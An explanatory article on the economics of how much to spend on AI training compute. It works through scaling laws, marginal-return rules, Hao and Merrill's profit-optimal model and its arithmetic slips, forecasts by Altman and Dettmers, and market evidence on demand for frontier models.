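# Economic models of optimal investment in AI training and when scaling stops paying

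## The spending rule and what it needs to know

Training a large AI system costs money before the system earns any, and a bigger training run generally produces a better system. Economists and AI researchers start from these two facts to model how much a firm, or a whole economy, should spend on computing power, and at what point another dollar of spending returns less than a dollar. Their models combine machine-learning research on how performance improves with computing power with the microeconomics of how a firm decides how much of an input to buy. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and projected $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

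### What the money buys

Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system, and researchers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters on a huge body of text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, until the model predicts the next token well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. The developer pays to train a model once and can then copy it any number of times for almost nothing, but every use adds an inference cost.

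A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its compute. The best known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 language models and fitted one equation to their errors. People call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

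L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, which the team estimated at 1.69, is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The fitted values were A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

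Training compute is roughly C = 6ND, so on a fixed budget more parameters mean fewer tokens. Gopher, an earlier model, had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same compute. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. If a developer always splits the budget optimally, the loss depends only on C, and the avoidable part, the loss above E, shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15). Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes about ninety times the compute.

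These numbers are uncertain. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026), which models a profit-maximising developer, lists later estimates of the two exponents that range from 0.18 to 0.37. With both exponents at 0.2, a tenfold increase in compute removes only 21% of the avoidable loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those it was fitted to and found that its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. This is a problem for investors, who mostly want predictions for a run larger than any yet made.

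A dollar also buys more each year because hardware and algorithms both improve. Hardware efficiency is the number of FLOP per dollar. *GATE* (2025), which presents a model of the whole economy by the research group Epoch AI, uses an NVIDIA H100 chip as its benchmark. The chip costs about $30,000 and performs 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^18 FLOP a year for each dollar. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability each FLOP yields relative to a base year, and it rises as better methods reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Hao and Merrill use growth rates from Epoch AI, in which hardware efficiency multiplies by 1.37 each year and algorithmic efficiency by 3, so a dollar buys about 4.1 times as much effective compute as it did the year before.

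The algorithmic part of that figure is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. In one, based on 231 language models, the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold efficiency gain a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares pairs of models directly and finds compute reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median near tenfold a year. The paper describes this method as quite unreliable.

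A deeper problem with treating effective compute as a simple product is that algorithmic gains may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that growing compute budgets, more than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured gains, because some methods help far more at large scale than at small. *Efficiency vs Capability* reports a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which scale-dependent changes account for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else. If that is right, a developer who stopped buying more compute would also lose much of the algorithmic progress.

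### The marginal rule

Write V(C) for the value a developer expects from training with C units of effective compute, and p for the price of a unit. The developer's net gain is V(C) − pC. It grows as long as one more unit adds more value than it costs, so spending should rise until the marginal expected return equals the marginal cost:

V′(C) = p

Spending should stop at the level where this holds, because beyond it one more dollar returns less than a dollar. Multiplying both sides by C shows that optimal spending, pC, equals C·V′(C), which is about a hundred times the value of 1% more compute. A developer who expects 1% more compute to be worth $10 million should spend about $1 billion.

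The rule does not include the total value of the AI model. A developer could expect enormous revenue and still have little reason to spend more if a slightly worse model would earn nearly as much.

The rule has to use the expected return because developers commit to compute before they know the demand. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said the company could not buy $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027, even though its revenue might keep growing tenfold a year, because it would go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold (Fortune, 2026). Bankruptcy would also eliminate any later earnings. Including that loss in the cost of overspending lowers the level at which a developer should stop spending.

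Marginal cost can also differ from the list price. A small buyer pays about the same for each extra chip, but *GATE* assumes that the unit cost of compute rises steeply when the whole world tries to expand its stock quickly, because chip supply chains are slow to grow.

The same reasoning applies to dividing a budget between uses. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) shows that when a developer pays for both data and compute, the last dollar spent on each reduces the loss equally at the best allocation. OpenAI seems to have acted on this reasoning with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, partly because extra spending brought better returns in the training that follows the initial run on text. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so a smaller flagship run does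 not necessarily mean a smaller budget.

### Two value curves

The optimal budget depends on the shape of V. Suppose first that value rises with the logarithm of compute, V = k·ln(C), so that each doubling of compute adds the same number of dollars. Then V′(C) = k/C. Setting this equal to p gives C = k/p, so spending is pC = k, whatever the price. If k is $1 billion and a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, the developer buys 10^27 FLOP. If the price halves, the developer buys twice as much compute and still spends $1 billion.

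Suppose instead that value follows a power law, V = A·C^θ, with θ between 0 and 1. (This A sets the scale of the value and has nothing to do with the A in the Chinchilla formula.) Each doubling of compute now raises value by the same percentage. The rule gives θ·A·C^(θ−1) = p, so

C = (θA/p)^(1/(1−θ))

and spending is proportional to p^(−θ/(1−θ)). A fall in price now raises the budget, by an amount that depends heavily on θ. The last column of the table shows what a developer already at its optimum would get back, per dollar, from jumping straight to ten times the compute at today's price.

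| Value curve | Compute bought if the price halves | Spending if the price halves | Return per dollar on the next tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| k·ln(C) | 2 times | unchanged | $0.26 |
| A·C^θ, θ = 0.2 | 2.4 times | up 19% | $0.32 |
| A·C^θ, θ = 0.5 | 4 times | doubled | $0.48 |
| A·C^θ, θ = 0.8 | 32 times | 16 times | $0.74 |

Small differences in θ make a large difference to how fast the optimal budget grows. If effective compute gets 4.1 times cheaper every year and nothing else changes, the optimal budget stays flat under the logarithmic curve, grows about 42% a year at θ = 0.2 and grows 4.1-fold a year at θ = 0.5. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) puts the historical growth of investment in training compute at about 3.6-fold a year. That growth would be optimal under a fixed curve only if θ were a little under 0.5, though a smaller θ would be enough if the curve shifted upwards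 as more customers learned to use AI.

The logarithmic curve and the power law can both be derived from the same assumption about intelligence. In *Three Observations*, a 2025 essay, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on it. If value is proportional to intelligence, the logarithmic curve follows. If value is exponential in intelligence, the power law follows, because e^(θ·ln C) equals C^θ. Altman went further and called the value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential", from which he concluded that there was no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Value that grows super-exponentially with intelligence eventually exceeds any power law in spending, including those with θ above 1. Altman sells the product and offered no measurement of the curve, but its shape is what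 he and the sceptics disagree about.

### Where the rule breaks

The equation V′(C) = p gives the best choice only if each extra unit of compute is worth less than the one before. When θ is above 1, each extra unit is worth more, and the equation's solution is the worst amount to spend. A developer below that amount does better by buying less, while a developer above it gains more from each further dollar than from the last. The best choice is then to buy either no compute or as much as funds, chips and electricity allow, or enough to reach a part of the curve that flattens.

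Thresholds cause a similar problem. Suppose an AI model is worth $6 billion if it can do a certain job unaided and nothing otherwise, and training it to that point takes 10^28 FLOP. At a dollar per 10^18 FLOP, the training run costs $10 billion, so the optimal budget is zero. If the price halves, the run costs $5 billion and the optimal budget jumps to that amount. The optimal budget then shrinks with each further fall in price. A developer who considered only whether one more dollar would pay for itself would never start, because the marginal return is zero everywhere except at the threshold.

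Even a logarithmic value curve can have a threshold. An AI model needs some minimum compute, C₀, before anyone will pay for it, so a more realistic version is V = k·ln(C/C₀) above C₀ and zero below. Under the marginal rule, the developer should still spend k dollars. But it only makes a profit if k dollars buys more than about 2.7 times C₀. Otherwise it should not invest, even though spending k dollars satisfies the marginal condition exactly. The developer therefore needs to find the level where the last dollar returns a dollar, then check that the project as a whole beats not doing it.

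Customers can also stop caring about improvements past some threshold. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) retells a parable about aircraft. Airliners had improved in speed and capacity for many years before the Boeing 747, and people expected them to keep getting faster. Boeing was then putting its main effort into a supersonic airliner, which never entered service. Airliners today cruise at about the speed of the 747. Faster flight was technically possible, but too few passengers would pay what it cost.

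### Three meanings of "scaling stops paying"

People use "scaling stops paying" to describe different situations, which can occur separately. One is that *the next order of magnitude is not worth its price*. The table shows that a tenfold increase in compute at today's price loses money for any developer on these curves who has already spent the optimal amount, but the same increase may pay later. If effective compute gets 4.1 times cheaper each year, a tenfold increase becomes optimal after about 20 months under the logarithmic curve and after about 10 months at θ = 0.5. So even if ten times more compute would not pay today, that gives little reason to expect developers to stop growing their runs.

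Another meaning is that *spending stops growing*. Under the logarithmic curve, the optimal budget is flat from the start, but AI models keep getting bigger because compute gets cheaper. Spending could also stop growing for lack of money. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that exponential growth in inputs quickly becomes impossible to sustain, though it notes that investment showed no sign of slowing at the time. The *International AI Safety Report* describes one way it might slow, in which disappointing revenue leads companies to cut back and the fivefold annual growth in training compute falls off. Capability could still improve, but it would depend more on better algorithms.

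The third is that *the whole programme loses money*. In an example from Amodei, quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a company spends $100 million training a model in 2023. In 2024 the model brings in $200 million, and the company spends $1 billion training its successor. Leaving aside running costs, the first model has earned twice what it cost to train, but the company loses $800 million in 2024. A company can make losses like these even if every model pays for itself. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) also discusses this difference between the economics of a single model and the accounts of the company that trains it.

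The last and largest run can make the whole programme lose money. Suppose the $1 billion model earns $2 billion, and a $10 billion model after it earns only $5 billion. The three models together cost $11.1 billion and bring in $7.2 billion, so the programme loses money even though the first two were good investments. A developer using the marginal rule would have foreseen this only if its forecast for the last model was right. A programme that has lost money overall does not have to stop, since past spending cannot be recovered and only the return on the next dollar matters.

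### Why falling error does not settle the matter

The Chinchilla curve is smooth and easy to extrapolate, but an investment forecast also requires prices and revenue, which the curve does not include. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) comes close to forecasting from a curve alone. It fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and calculates that each further tenfold increase in compute raises the score by only one or two percentage points. A percentage point might be worth almost nothing or billions of dollars, depending on what the better model can do that the previous one could not.

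Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that a model can keep becoming more useful even as its accuracy curve flattens. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p (no longer a price), independently of the other steps, and that one mistake ruins the task. The longest task it completes half the time then has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. At 90% accuracy per step that is about 7 steps, at 99% about 69, and at 99.9% about 693. The second improvement adds only a tenth as many percentage points as the first, but it also makes the feasible task about ten times longer. The team's experiments didn't fit the formula exactly, since many models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models still sustained a simple task for many more steps, even where small models were already near-perfect on a single step.

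This refutes one bad argument against scaling, but it doesn't prove that scaling pays. If the error per step fell as slowly as Chinchilla's avoidable loss, in proportion to C^(−0.15), task length would grow as C^0.15. With value proportional to task length, θ would be 0.15, and halving the price of compute would justify only about 13% more spending. θ can be large only if errors fall faster than that or long tasks are worth disproportionately more than short ones. The second is plausible, since an AI that can finish a week's project replaces supervision as well as labour, but it doesn't follow from the scaling law or the formula for task length.

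Direct measurements of economic value are rare, and so far they point to low values of θ. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave professional tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or none. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about a 6% reduction in task time, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. An earlier experiment with translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), found a clearer reduction of 12.3% for the same increase. If value is proportional to work done per hour, these results imply θ of about 0.03 and 0.06, close to the logarithmic case, in which spending hardly responds to price.

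Those numbers measure what scaling is worth to someone using a chatbot, which may differ from its value in general. Merali also graded the AI models' output with no human involved, and its quality rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute. When people used the models, quality stayed flat at about 4.35 whichever model they used, because participants made the best models' drafts worse. Participants had only chat interfaces with limited tools, and tasks of an hour or less, whereas the case for heavy spending rests mostly on AI that does long pieces of work alone.

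### Whose return counts

A firm's V(C) includes only what the firm can collect. A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who invests to maximise everyone's welfare, also counts what customers gain beyond the price they pay and what other firms learn from the developer's research. The firm and the planner can therefore have different stopping points, even with the same technology and compute price. Hao and Merrill solve the problem for a monopolist. *GATE* solves the planner's problem, with an optional adjustment for investors who undervalue research because others share its benefits.

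The size of the gap again depends on the curve. Under the logarithmic curve, a firm that captures half of the value it creates spends half of what the planner would. Under a power law the ratio is 0.5^(1/(1−θ)), or 42% at θ = 0.2 and 25% at θ = 0.5, so the gap widens as value responds more strongly to compute. Competition can push spending the other way, because a developer that wins customers from a rival counts all of their payments as a return, while the planner counts only the improvement in what those customers get. The planner would also subtract harms to people who are neither buyers nor sellers. A firm can therefore stop too early or too late from society's point of view, even when it has followed the marginal rule exactly.

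## A developer choosing the most profitable model size

The marginal rule gives the right budget only if the developer already knows the value curve V. In a May 2026 paper, Hao and Merrill build this curve from assumptions about what customers will pay for. They model a developer that trains a single language model, sells its output by the token and has no competitors. The developer chooses the numbers of parameters (n), training tokens (d) and output tokens to sell (t) that maximize its profit.

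### What customers pay for

The price of an output token depends on the model's quality, q, and on how many tokens the developer sells:

p = ω·f(q) − δt

The factor ω sets how much customers pay for quality, and δ is how far the price must fall to sell one more token. The highest possible price is therefore ω·f(q), at which the first token would sell.

The function f comes from an assumption about thresholds. Each potential customer needs some minimum quality before the model is any use to them. Someone who wants help with emails has a low threshold, and an engineer who wants a program written unaided has a high one. Hao and Merrill assume that the density of customers with threshold x is proportional to 1/x^(1+γ). Adding up everyone whose threshold lies between 1, the lowest quality anyone will pay for, and q gives

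f(q) = (1 − q^(−γ))/γ, or ln(q) when γ = 0

The exponent γ is the demand curvature, which measures how fast willingness to pay flattens as quality rises. Suppose quality doubles from 10 to 20. At γ = −1, f rises from 9 to 19, so the ceiling price roughly doubles too. At γ = 0, f rises from 2.3 to 3.0. At γ = 1, f rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and can never exceed 1. Hao and Merrill treat γ = −1 as the most favourable case and γ = 0 as a reasonable default, with significant uncertainty.

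Quality is roughly the inverse of the avoidable loss, so halving the avoidable loss doubles q. In place of the Chinchilla formula, Hao and Merrill use a simpler one:

q = min{a·n^α, b·d^β}

Here a is parameter efficiency and b is data efficiency, and better methods raise both. Quality is the smaller of a·n^α and b·d^β, so if they are 9 and 10, quality is 9 and the developer has paid to train on some text that made no difference. In the Chinchilla formula, extra data can partly make up for missing parameters, but the elasticity of substitution is about 0.76, so parameters and data still work best when they grow together. The simpler formula rules out training a smaller model on extra data to reduce running costs, which developers do in practice.

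Training a model with n parameters on d tokens takes 6nd FLOP, and generating each output token takes 2n. In this section, E is hardware efficiency in FLOP per dollar, not the irreducible loss. Training therefore costs 6nd/E dollars, and serving t tokens costs 2nt/E. With a trillion parameters and 10^18 FLOP per dollar, serving a million tokens costs $2. Hao and Merrill treat training data as free.

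### Reducing three choices to one

Profit is revenue minus both costs:

π = ω·f(q)·t − δt² − (6nd + 2nt)/E

For any given model, the developer should keep selling until one more token adds nothing to profit. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

t* = (ω·f(q) − 2n/E) / (2δ)

At this level of sales, the price is halfway between the ceiling and the serving cost. If the ceiling is $10 per million tokens and serving costs $2, the developer charges $6 and keeps a margin of $4. Substituting t* back into the profit function leaves

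π = (ω·f(q) − 2n/E)²/(4δ) − 6nd/E

The first term is gross profit, or revenue after inference costs but before training costs. It contains a square because a better model lets the developer sell more tokens and earn more on each. If the ceiling rises from $10 to $12 and the serving cost stays at $2, the margin and sales each rise by 25%, so gross profit rises by 56%.

The number of training tokens then follows from the number of parameters. Any excess of one input over the other costs money and adds no quality, so the most profitable model has a·n^α = b·d^β. Estimates of α and β are close to each other, and Hao and Merrill set them equal, at about 0.3. The best number of training tokens is then a fixed multiple of the number of parameters, d = ρn, where ρ = (a/b)^(1/α). That leaves profit as a function of model size alone:

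π(n) = (ω·f(a·n^α) − 2n/E)²/(4δ) − 6ρn²/E

Training cost rises with the square of the parameter count n, because a model with twice the parameters also needs twice the data. Gross profit grows much more slowly, only as about n^0.6 even at γ = −1, so there is always a size beyond which a larger model loses money.

### The three theorems

This function has no simple general solution, so Hao and Merrill prove upper bounds on how the best choices grow as technology improves. The bounds ignore constant factors and hold in the long run.

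Theorem 1 covers every γ except zero. Optimal training spending grows no faster than

a^(−2γ/(1+αγ)) · (E/ρ)^((1−αγ)/(1+αγ))

At γ = −1 and α = 0.3, this allows the number of parameters to grow at most as fast as E^1.43 and spending at most as fast as E^1.86, so doubling hardware efficiency could justify at most about 3.6 times the spending. The exponents are smaller at higher values of γ.

Theorem 2 covers the case γ = 0, where spending is at most a²E/ρ. If a and ρ stay fixed, spending can grow at most in proportion to hardware efficiency.

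Theorem 3 covers a developer who has run out of data and trains on all D available tokens. The best number of parameters, n*, is (b/a)^(1/α)·D^(β/α), and training spending is 6n*D/E, where E is hardware efficiency. Hardware efficiency does not affect the best model size, because parameters beyond that size add no quality when data are scarce. The training run therefore needs a fixed number of FLOP, and spending falls as each FLOP gets cheaper. If hardware efficiency grows by 37% a year and nothing else changes, spending falls by 27% a year.

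More data would reverse this, since spending grows roughly with the square of D. To keep training compute growing fivefold a year, the supply of useful data would have to grow about 2.2-fold a year. Better data efficiency also raises spending, because the same text can then support a larger model. (The paper's abstract states the opposite, but the theorem is clear.)

The size of the fall depends on the strict minimum in the quality formula. Under the Chinchilla formula, extra parameters keep reducing the loss a little even when data are fixed. Once the shortage of data accounts for most of the avoidable loss, optimal spending would still fall, but by about 7% a year instead of 27%.

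### The comparison with actual growth

Hao and Merrill then compare their bounds with the actual growth of training compute, which Epoch AI puts at fivefold a year. They apply the 1.37-fold growth in hardware efficiency to E. They treat the threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency as growth in the product ab and split it equally, so a and b each grow by a factor of √3.

The bound on spending growth is 7.59-fold a year at γ = −1 and 4.11-fold at γ = 0. Actual growth is fivefold a year, which matches the bound at γ ≈ −0.77. Hao and Merrill conclude that developers are expanding faster than is profitable if γ = 0, but that the trend could be profitable if demand barely flattens as quality rises.

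This comparison mixes units, because the fivefold figure counts FLOP and the bounds are in dollars. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts annual growth at fivefold for training compute and 3.5-fold for training costs. Dividing 5 by the paper's own 1.37 gives a similar number, 3.65. That is below the bound of 4.11, so the comparison no longer shows overspending at γ = 0. The break-even value on the bound moves from −0.77 to −0.62.

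There is also an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the conclusion. The printed formula gives 8.62 at γ = −1 and α = 0.3, not 7.59. The figure of 4.11 is more of a problem because the formula in Theorem 1 gives growth of about 1.4-fold when γ is just above or below zero, so the bound jumps at γ = 0 for no economic reason. The jump occurs because the proof of Theorem 2 replaces a logarithm, which hardly grows, with a much faster-growing power of n.

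An upper bound can't show that a given rate of growth is profitable, because spending could grow more slowly than the bound and still be far too high. Hao and Merrill expect that their bounds could be tightened.

### Solving for the optimum

An approximate solution is possible if one ignores the cost of inference. Hao and Merrill do not give it, but it follows from their profit function. Gross profit is then ω²f(q)²/(4δ), and quality rises with training compute to the power α/2. The marginal rule sets spending equal to the value of a 1% increase in compute times a hundred, which gives

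optimal training spending = (αω²/4δ) · f(q) · q^(−γ)

When γ = 0, this is proportional to ln(q), so spending grows slowly. At the paper's growth rates, a developer whose model has ten times the minimum saleable quality should increase spending by about 27% over the next year. At a hundred times the minimum, the increase is 13%, which is close to the flat spending of the logarithmic value curve.

When γ is negative, f(q) keeps growing as a power of q, and optimal spending grows exponentially as technology improves. At γ = −1, optimal spending grows 5.5-fold a year. The actual growth rate of 3.65-fold a year would be optimal at γ ≈ −0.82.

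When γ is positive, spending rises at first and then falls. It peaks when the ceiling price reaches half its maximum. Beyond that point, better quality wins so few new customers that the developer should spend less on each new model, even though compute keeps getting cheaper and each model is still better than the last.

The formula also gives the training budget as a share of gross profit. With q = 10, a developer should spend about 33% of gross profit on training at γ = −1, 13% at γ = 0 and 3% at γ = 1.

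The approximation also changes one of the paper's qualitative conclusions. In Theorem 1, better parameter efficiency lowers the bound on spending and better data efficiency raises it. In the approximate solution, the two efficiencies affect spending only through the product ab, so both kinds of progress raise spending if γ is negative and eventually lower it if γ is positive. Better data efficiency still shifts a run towards more parameters and less text.

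### How algorithmic progress enters

The 5.5-fold figure depends heavily on how the model treats algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* measures algorithmic progress as a saving in compute, so a threefold gain means a developer can reach the same quality with a third of the compute.

In Hao and Merrill's model, C FLOP of training compute produce a quality of √(ab)·(C/6)^(α/2). To get the same quality from a third of the compute, ab has to rise by a factor of 3^α, or about 1.39. They instead let ab triple each year, which cuts the compute needed for the same quality to about one thirty-ninth. This is far faster than any of the usual estimates of yearly progress.

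With the smaller figure, the model becomes the power-law value curve V = A·C^θ when γ is negative, where C is effective compute and θ = −αγ. In the most favourable case, γ = −1, θ is only 0.3 and optimal spending grows 1.8-fold a year. Growth of 3.65-fold would require γ ≈ −1.6, which means willingness to pay rises faster than quality. Hao and Merrill mention that possibility for readers who expect AI to be exceptionally transformative, but exclude it from their analysis.

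The table compares yearly growth in training spending under each version. A figure below 1 means spending shrinks. When γ is not zero, the two columns on the optimum show long-run rates.

| γ | Hao and Merrill's bound | Optimum if ab triples | Optimum if compute savings triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 8.6× (printed as 7.59×) | 5.5× | 1.8× |
| −0.5 | 2.9× | 2.0× | 1.3× |
| 0 | 4.1× | 1.27× at q = 10, then slower | 1.10× at q = 10, then slower |
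| 0.5 | 0.78× | 0.76× | 0.91× |

Actual spending, at 3.5-fold to 3.65-fold a year, is growing faster than every entry in the last column.

Including the cost of inference raises some of these numbers. If demand is so large that training is a minor expense, the cost of serving a big model limits its size. Training spending can then grow at the full rate in Theorem 1. At γ = −1, that rate is 8.6-fold if ab triples and 2.9-fold if compute savings triple. The 2.9-fold rate is still slower than actual growth. At γ = 0, spending grows 1.37-fold. This phase is temporary, because training's share of gross profit rises by 37% a year until training is no longer a minor expense.

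Another assumption has the opposite effect. Hao and Merrill assume that the ceiling price is proportional to the number of customers whose threshold the model meets. A more ordinary assumption is that new customers buy more tokens at the same prices. Gross profit would then be proportional to f(q) instead of its square, and θ would halve. At γ = −1, optimal spending would grow only 1.3-fold a year.

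The strongest defence of current spending within the model is that the market is growing. Hao and Merrill hold ω and δ fixed, so only quality can raise demand, but many customers are still learning to use AI models that are already good enough for them. If the market, measured by ω²/δ, grew about 60% a year for such reasons, 3.65-fold growth in spending would be optimal at γ = −1. At γ = 0, the market would have to grow more than threefold a year. Fast growth in spending therefore doesn't prove that developers are making a mistake, but if γ is near zero, they need customers to arrive for reasons other than better models.

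### Altman's and Dettmers's forecasts

Altman argued that exponentially growing investment need not stop soon, but this conclusion needs weaker assumptions than the ones he gave. In the model, optimal spending grows exponentially as long as γ is negative and hardware or algorithms keep improving exponentially. Hao and Merrill accept that much, provided data do not run out. But if intelligence is the logarithm of resources, as Altman proposed, then willingness to pay is exponential in intelligence for negative γ and linear in it at γ = 0. No constant value of γ makes it super-exponential. Altman's conclusion could therefore be right even if his super-exponential claim is wrong. However, exponential growth could mean 30% a year or 400% a year, which require very different amounts of money.

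Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a fall of more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, though it varied between tasks. Hao and Merrill's monopolist always charges more than half the ceiling for a given quality, so cheaper inference could at most halve its price. Tenfold falls therefore suggest that competition is forcing prices down, and that a developer earns high margins on a given level of quality for only a short time.

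Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, expects hardware progress to end. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argued that the performance of AI chips per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as arithmetic with fewer bits. Steady progress in AI requires exponentially more computation. Dettmers argued that better chips had supplied this for years at a roughly steady cost, but that the cost would now have to grow exponentially. He concluded that scaling had perhaps one or two years left.

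Hao and Merrill test this by holding E constant. Their bounds fall to 4.66-fold a year at γ = −1 (the formula gives 4.80) and threefold at γ = 0. Both are below fivefold. The comparison is fair here because, if hardware stopped improving, a developer would need five times as much money to buy five times as much compute. Hao and Merrill therefore agree with Dettmers that the current growth in training compute would not be profitable in that case.

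The approximate solution gives a less dramatic result. If algorithmic savings continue to triple each year, stalled hardware reduces the optimal growth of spending at γ = −1 from 1.8-fold to 1.6-fold a year. Growth in training compute would fall more, from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year, because the same money would no longer buy more FLOP each year. Nothing in the model makes scaling stop after one or two years, which would require a limit on funding, electricity or data.

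Hardware progress has not stalled so far. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, faster than the rate Hao and Merrill used. It barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. That pattern fits Dettmers's account of one-off gains, but not the claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018. In a debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dan Fu of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI replied that developers still leave much of existing chips' performance unused. Using it would raise E in the model just as a better chip would.

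### Evidence on demand curvature

Nobody has estimated γ directly. The value of −0.77 comes from assuming that developers are already spending the right amount, so it cannot be evidence that they are. Data on which AI models people choose are more informative, though they measure something slightly different from γ.

In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* reported that a 10-point increase in a model's measured intelligence went with 20% more traffic from software developers, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. In Hao and Merrill's model, sales are roughly proportional to f(q), so one would expect a weaker response as demand flattens.

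The fall looks too fast to be explained by flattening alone. Suppose index points rise linearly with ln(q). If γ were negative, the percentage response of sales to each extra point would settle at a constant. At γ = 0, it would shrink in proportion to 1/ln(q), and a drop from 69% to 20% would require ln(q) to almost triple in under a year. For example, a model with ten times the minimum quality would have had to reach several hundred times the minimum. Either γ is well above zero, or something else changed, most likely the quality of cheaper rivals. The estimate is also only a correlation, and it measures traffic rather than revenue.

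Most of the other evidence comes from OpenRouter, which connects software developers to about 400 AI models. 李, in *AI模型遭遇消费降级*, cites a finding by the technology news site The Information that ten leading high-performance models' share of usage fell from 55% in early 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026. Tunguz (2026), in *Model Release Exhaustion*, found that 84% of OpenRouter's tokens did not come from state-of-the-art models. The six models that produced most of those tokens offered about 77% of the frontier's performance for 2.5% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Many customers evidently have quality thresholds well below the best available.

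Token counts make this look worse for frontier developers than it is. Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, tracked OpenRouter for about six weeks and found that roughly 80% of the volume went to models that charge under $1 per million input tokens, while 3.3% went to models that charge $5 or more. But if the cheaper models charged 20 cents on average, the two groups would bring in about the same amount from input tokens. The cloud company Vercel, which runs a similar service used by more than 200,000 teams, reported shares of spending. In April 2026, Anthropic received 61%, Google 21% and OpenAI 12%, even though Google led in tokens. Customers who need high quality still pay a lot for it, and V depends on what they pay.

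All of these figures describe how customers choose between models on sale at the same time. Some customers may switch to a cheaper model because it now meets their threshold, in which case they gain nothing from further improvement at the frontier. But new frontier models also make new uses possible, and market shares do not measure the value of those uses. Revenue from frontier models can also rise while their market share falls, if the market grows fast enough.

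The experiments on how much time better models save professionals and translators come closer to measuring how willingness to pay responds to quality itself. If willingness to pay is proportional to work done per hour, and quality is proportional to compute to the power 0.15, then 1% more quality raises willingness to pay by about 0.2% based on the results for professionals, or 0.4% based on those for translators. In the model, that response is always at least −γ, so γ could be no lower than about −0.2 on the first estimate or −0.4 on the second. With algorithmic savings tripling each year, optimal spending at those values would grow by about 9% or 21% a year in the long run. Current growth in spending could therefore be optimal only if the market were growing fast, or if demand for AI that works alone for days, which the experiments didn't cover, followed a very different curve.

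## Dividing a compute budget between training, use and experiments, and choosing when to train

Hao and Merrill assume a developer that trains one model, sells its output and runs no experiments. The developer also trains immediately, even though the same model would cost several times less a year later. Real developers have to divide their compute between training, running finished models and research, and decide when to start each training run.

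### Training more or running for longer

A developer can often reach the same performance in two ways. It can train a better model, or it can let a weaker one use more compute on each task, for example by producing many answers and keeping the best. Let T be training compute and ι (iota) the inference multiplier, which is the compute a model spends on each task relative to a single quick answer. A simple formula for capability is

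capability = T × ι^(1/m)

Here m determines how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 10^m times as much inference compute to perform equally well, or ten times as much at m = 1 and a hundred times as much at m = 2.

Let I be all the inference compute that customers will use over the model's life. For a given number of tasks, I is proportional to ι. If the developer increases T by 1%, it can cut I by about m% and keep capability the same. The change costs 1% of T and saves m% of I, so it pays as long as T is less than mI. The cheapest way to reach any given capability is therefore

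T = m·I

The developer should spend half of its combined training and inference budget on training if m = 1, and two thirds if m = 2.

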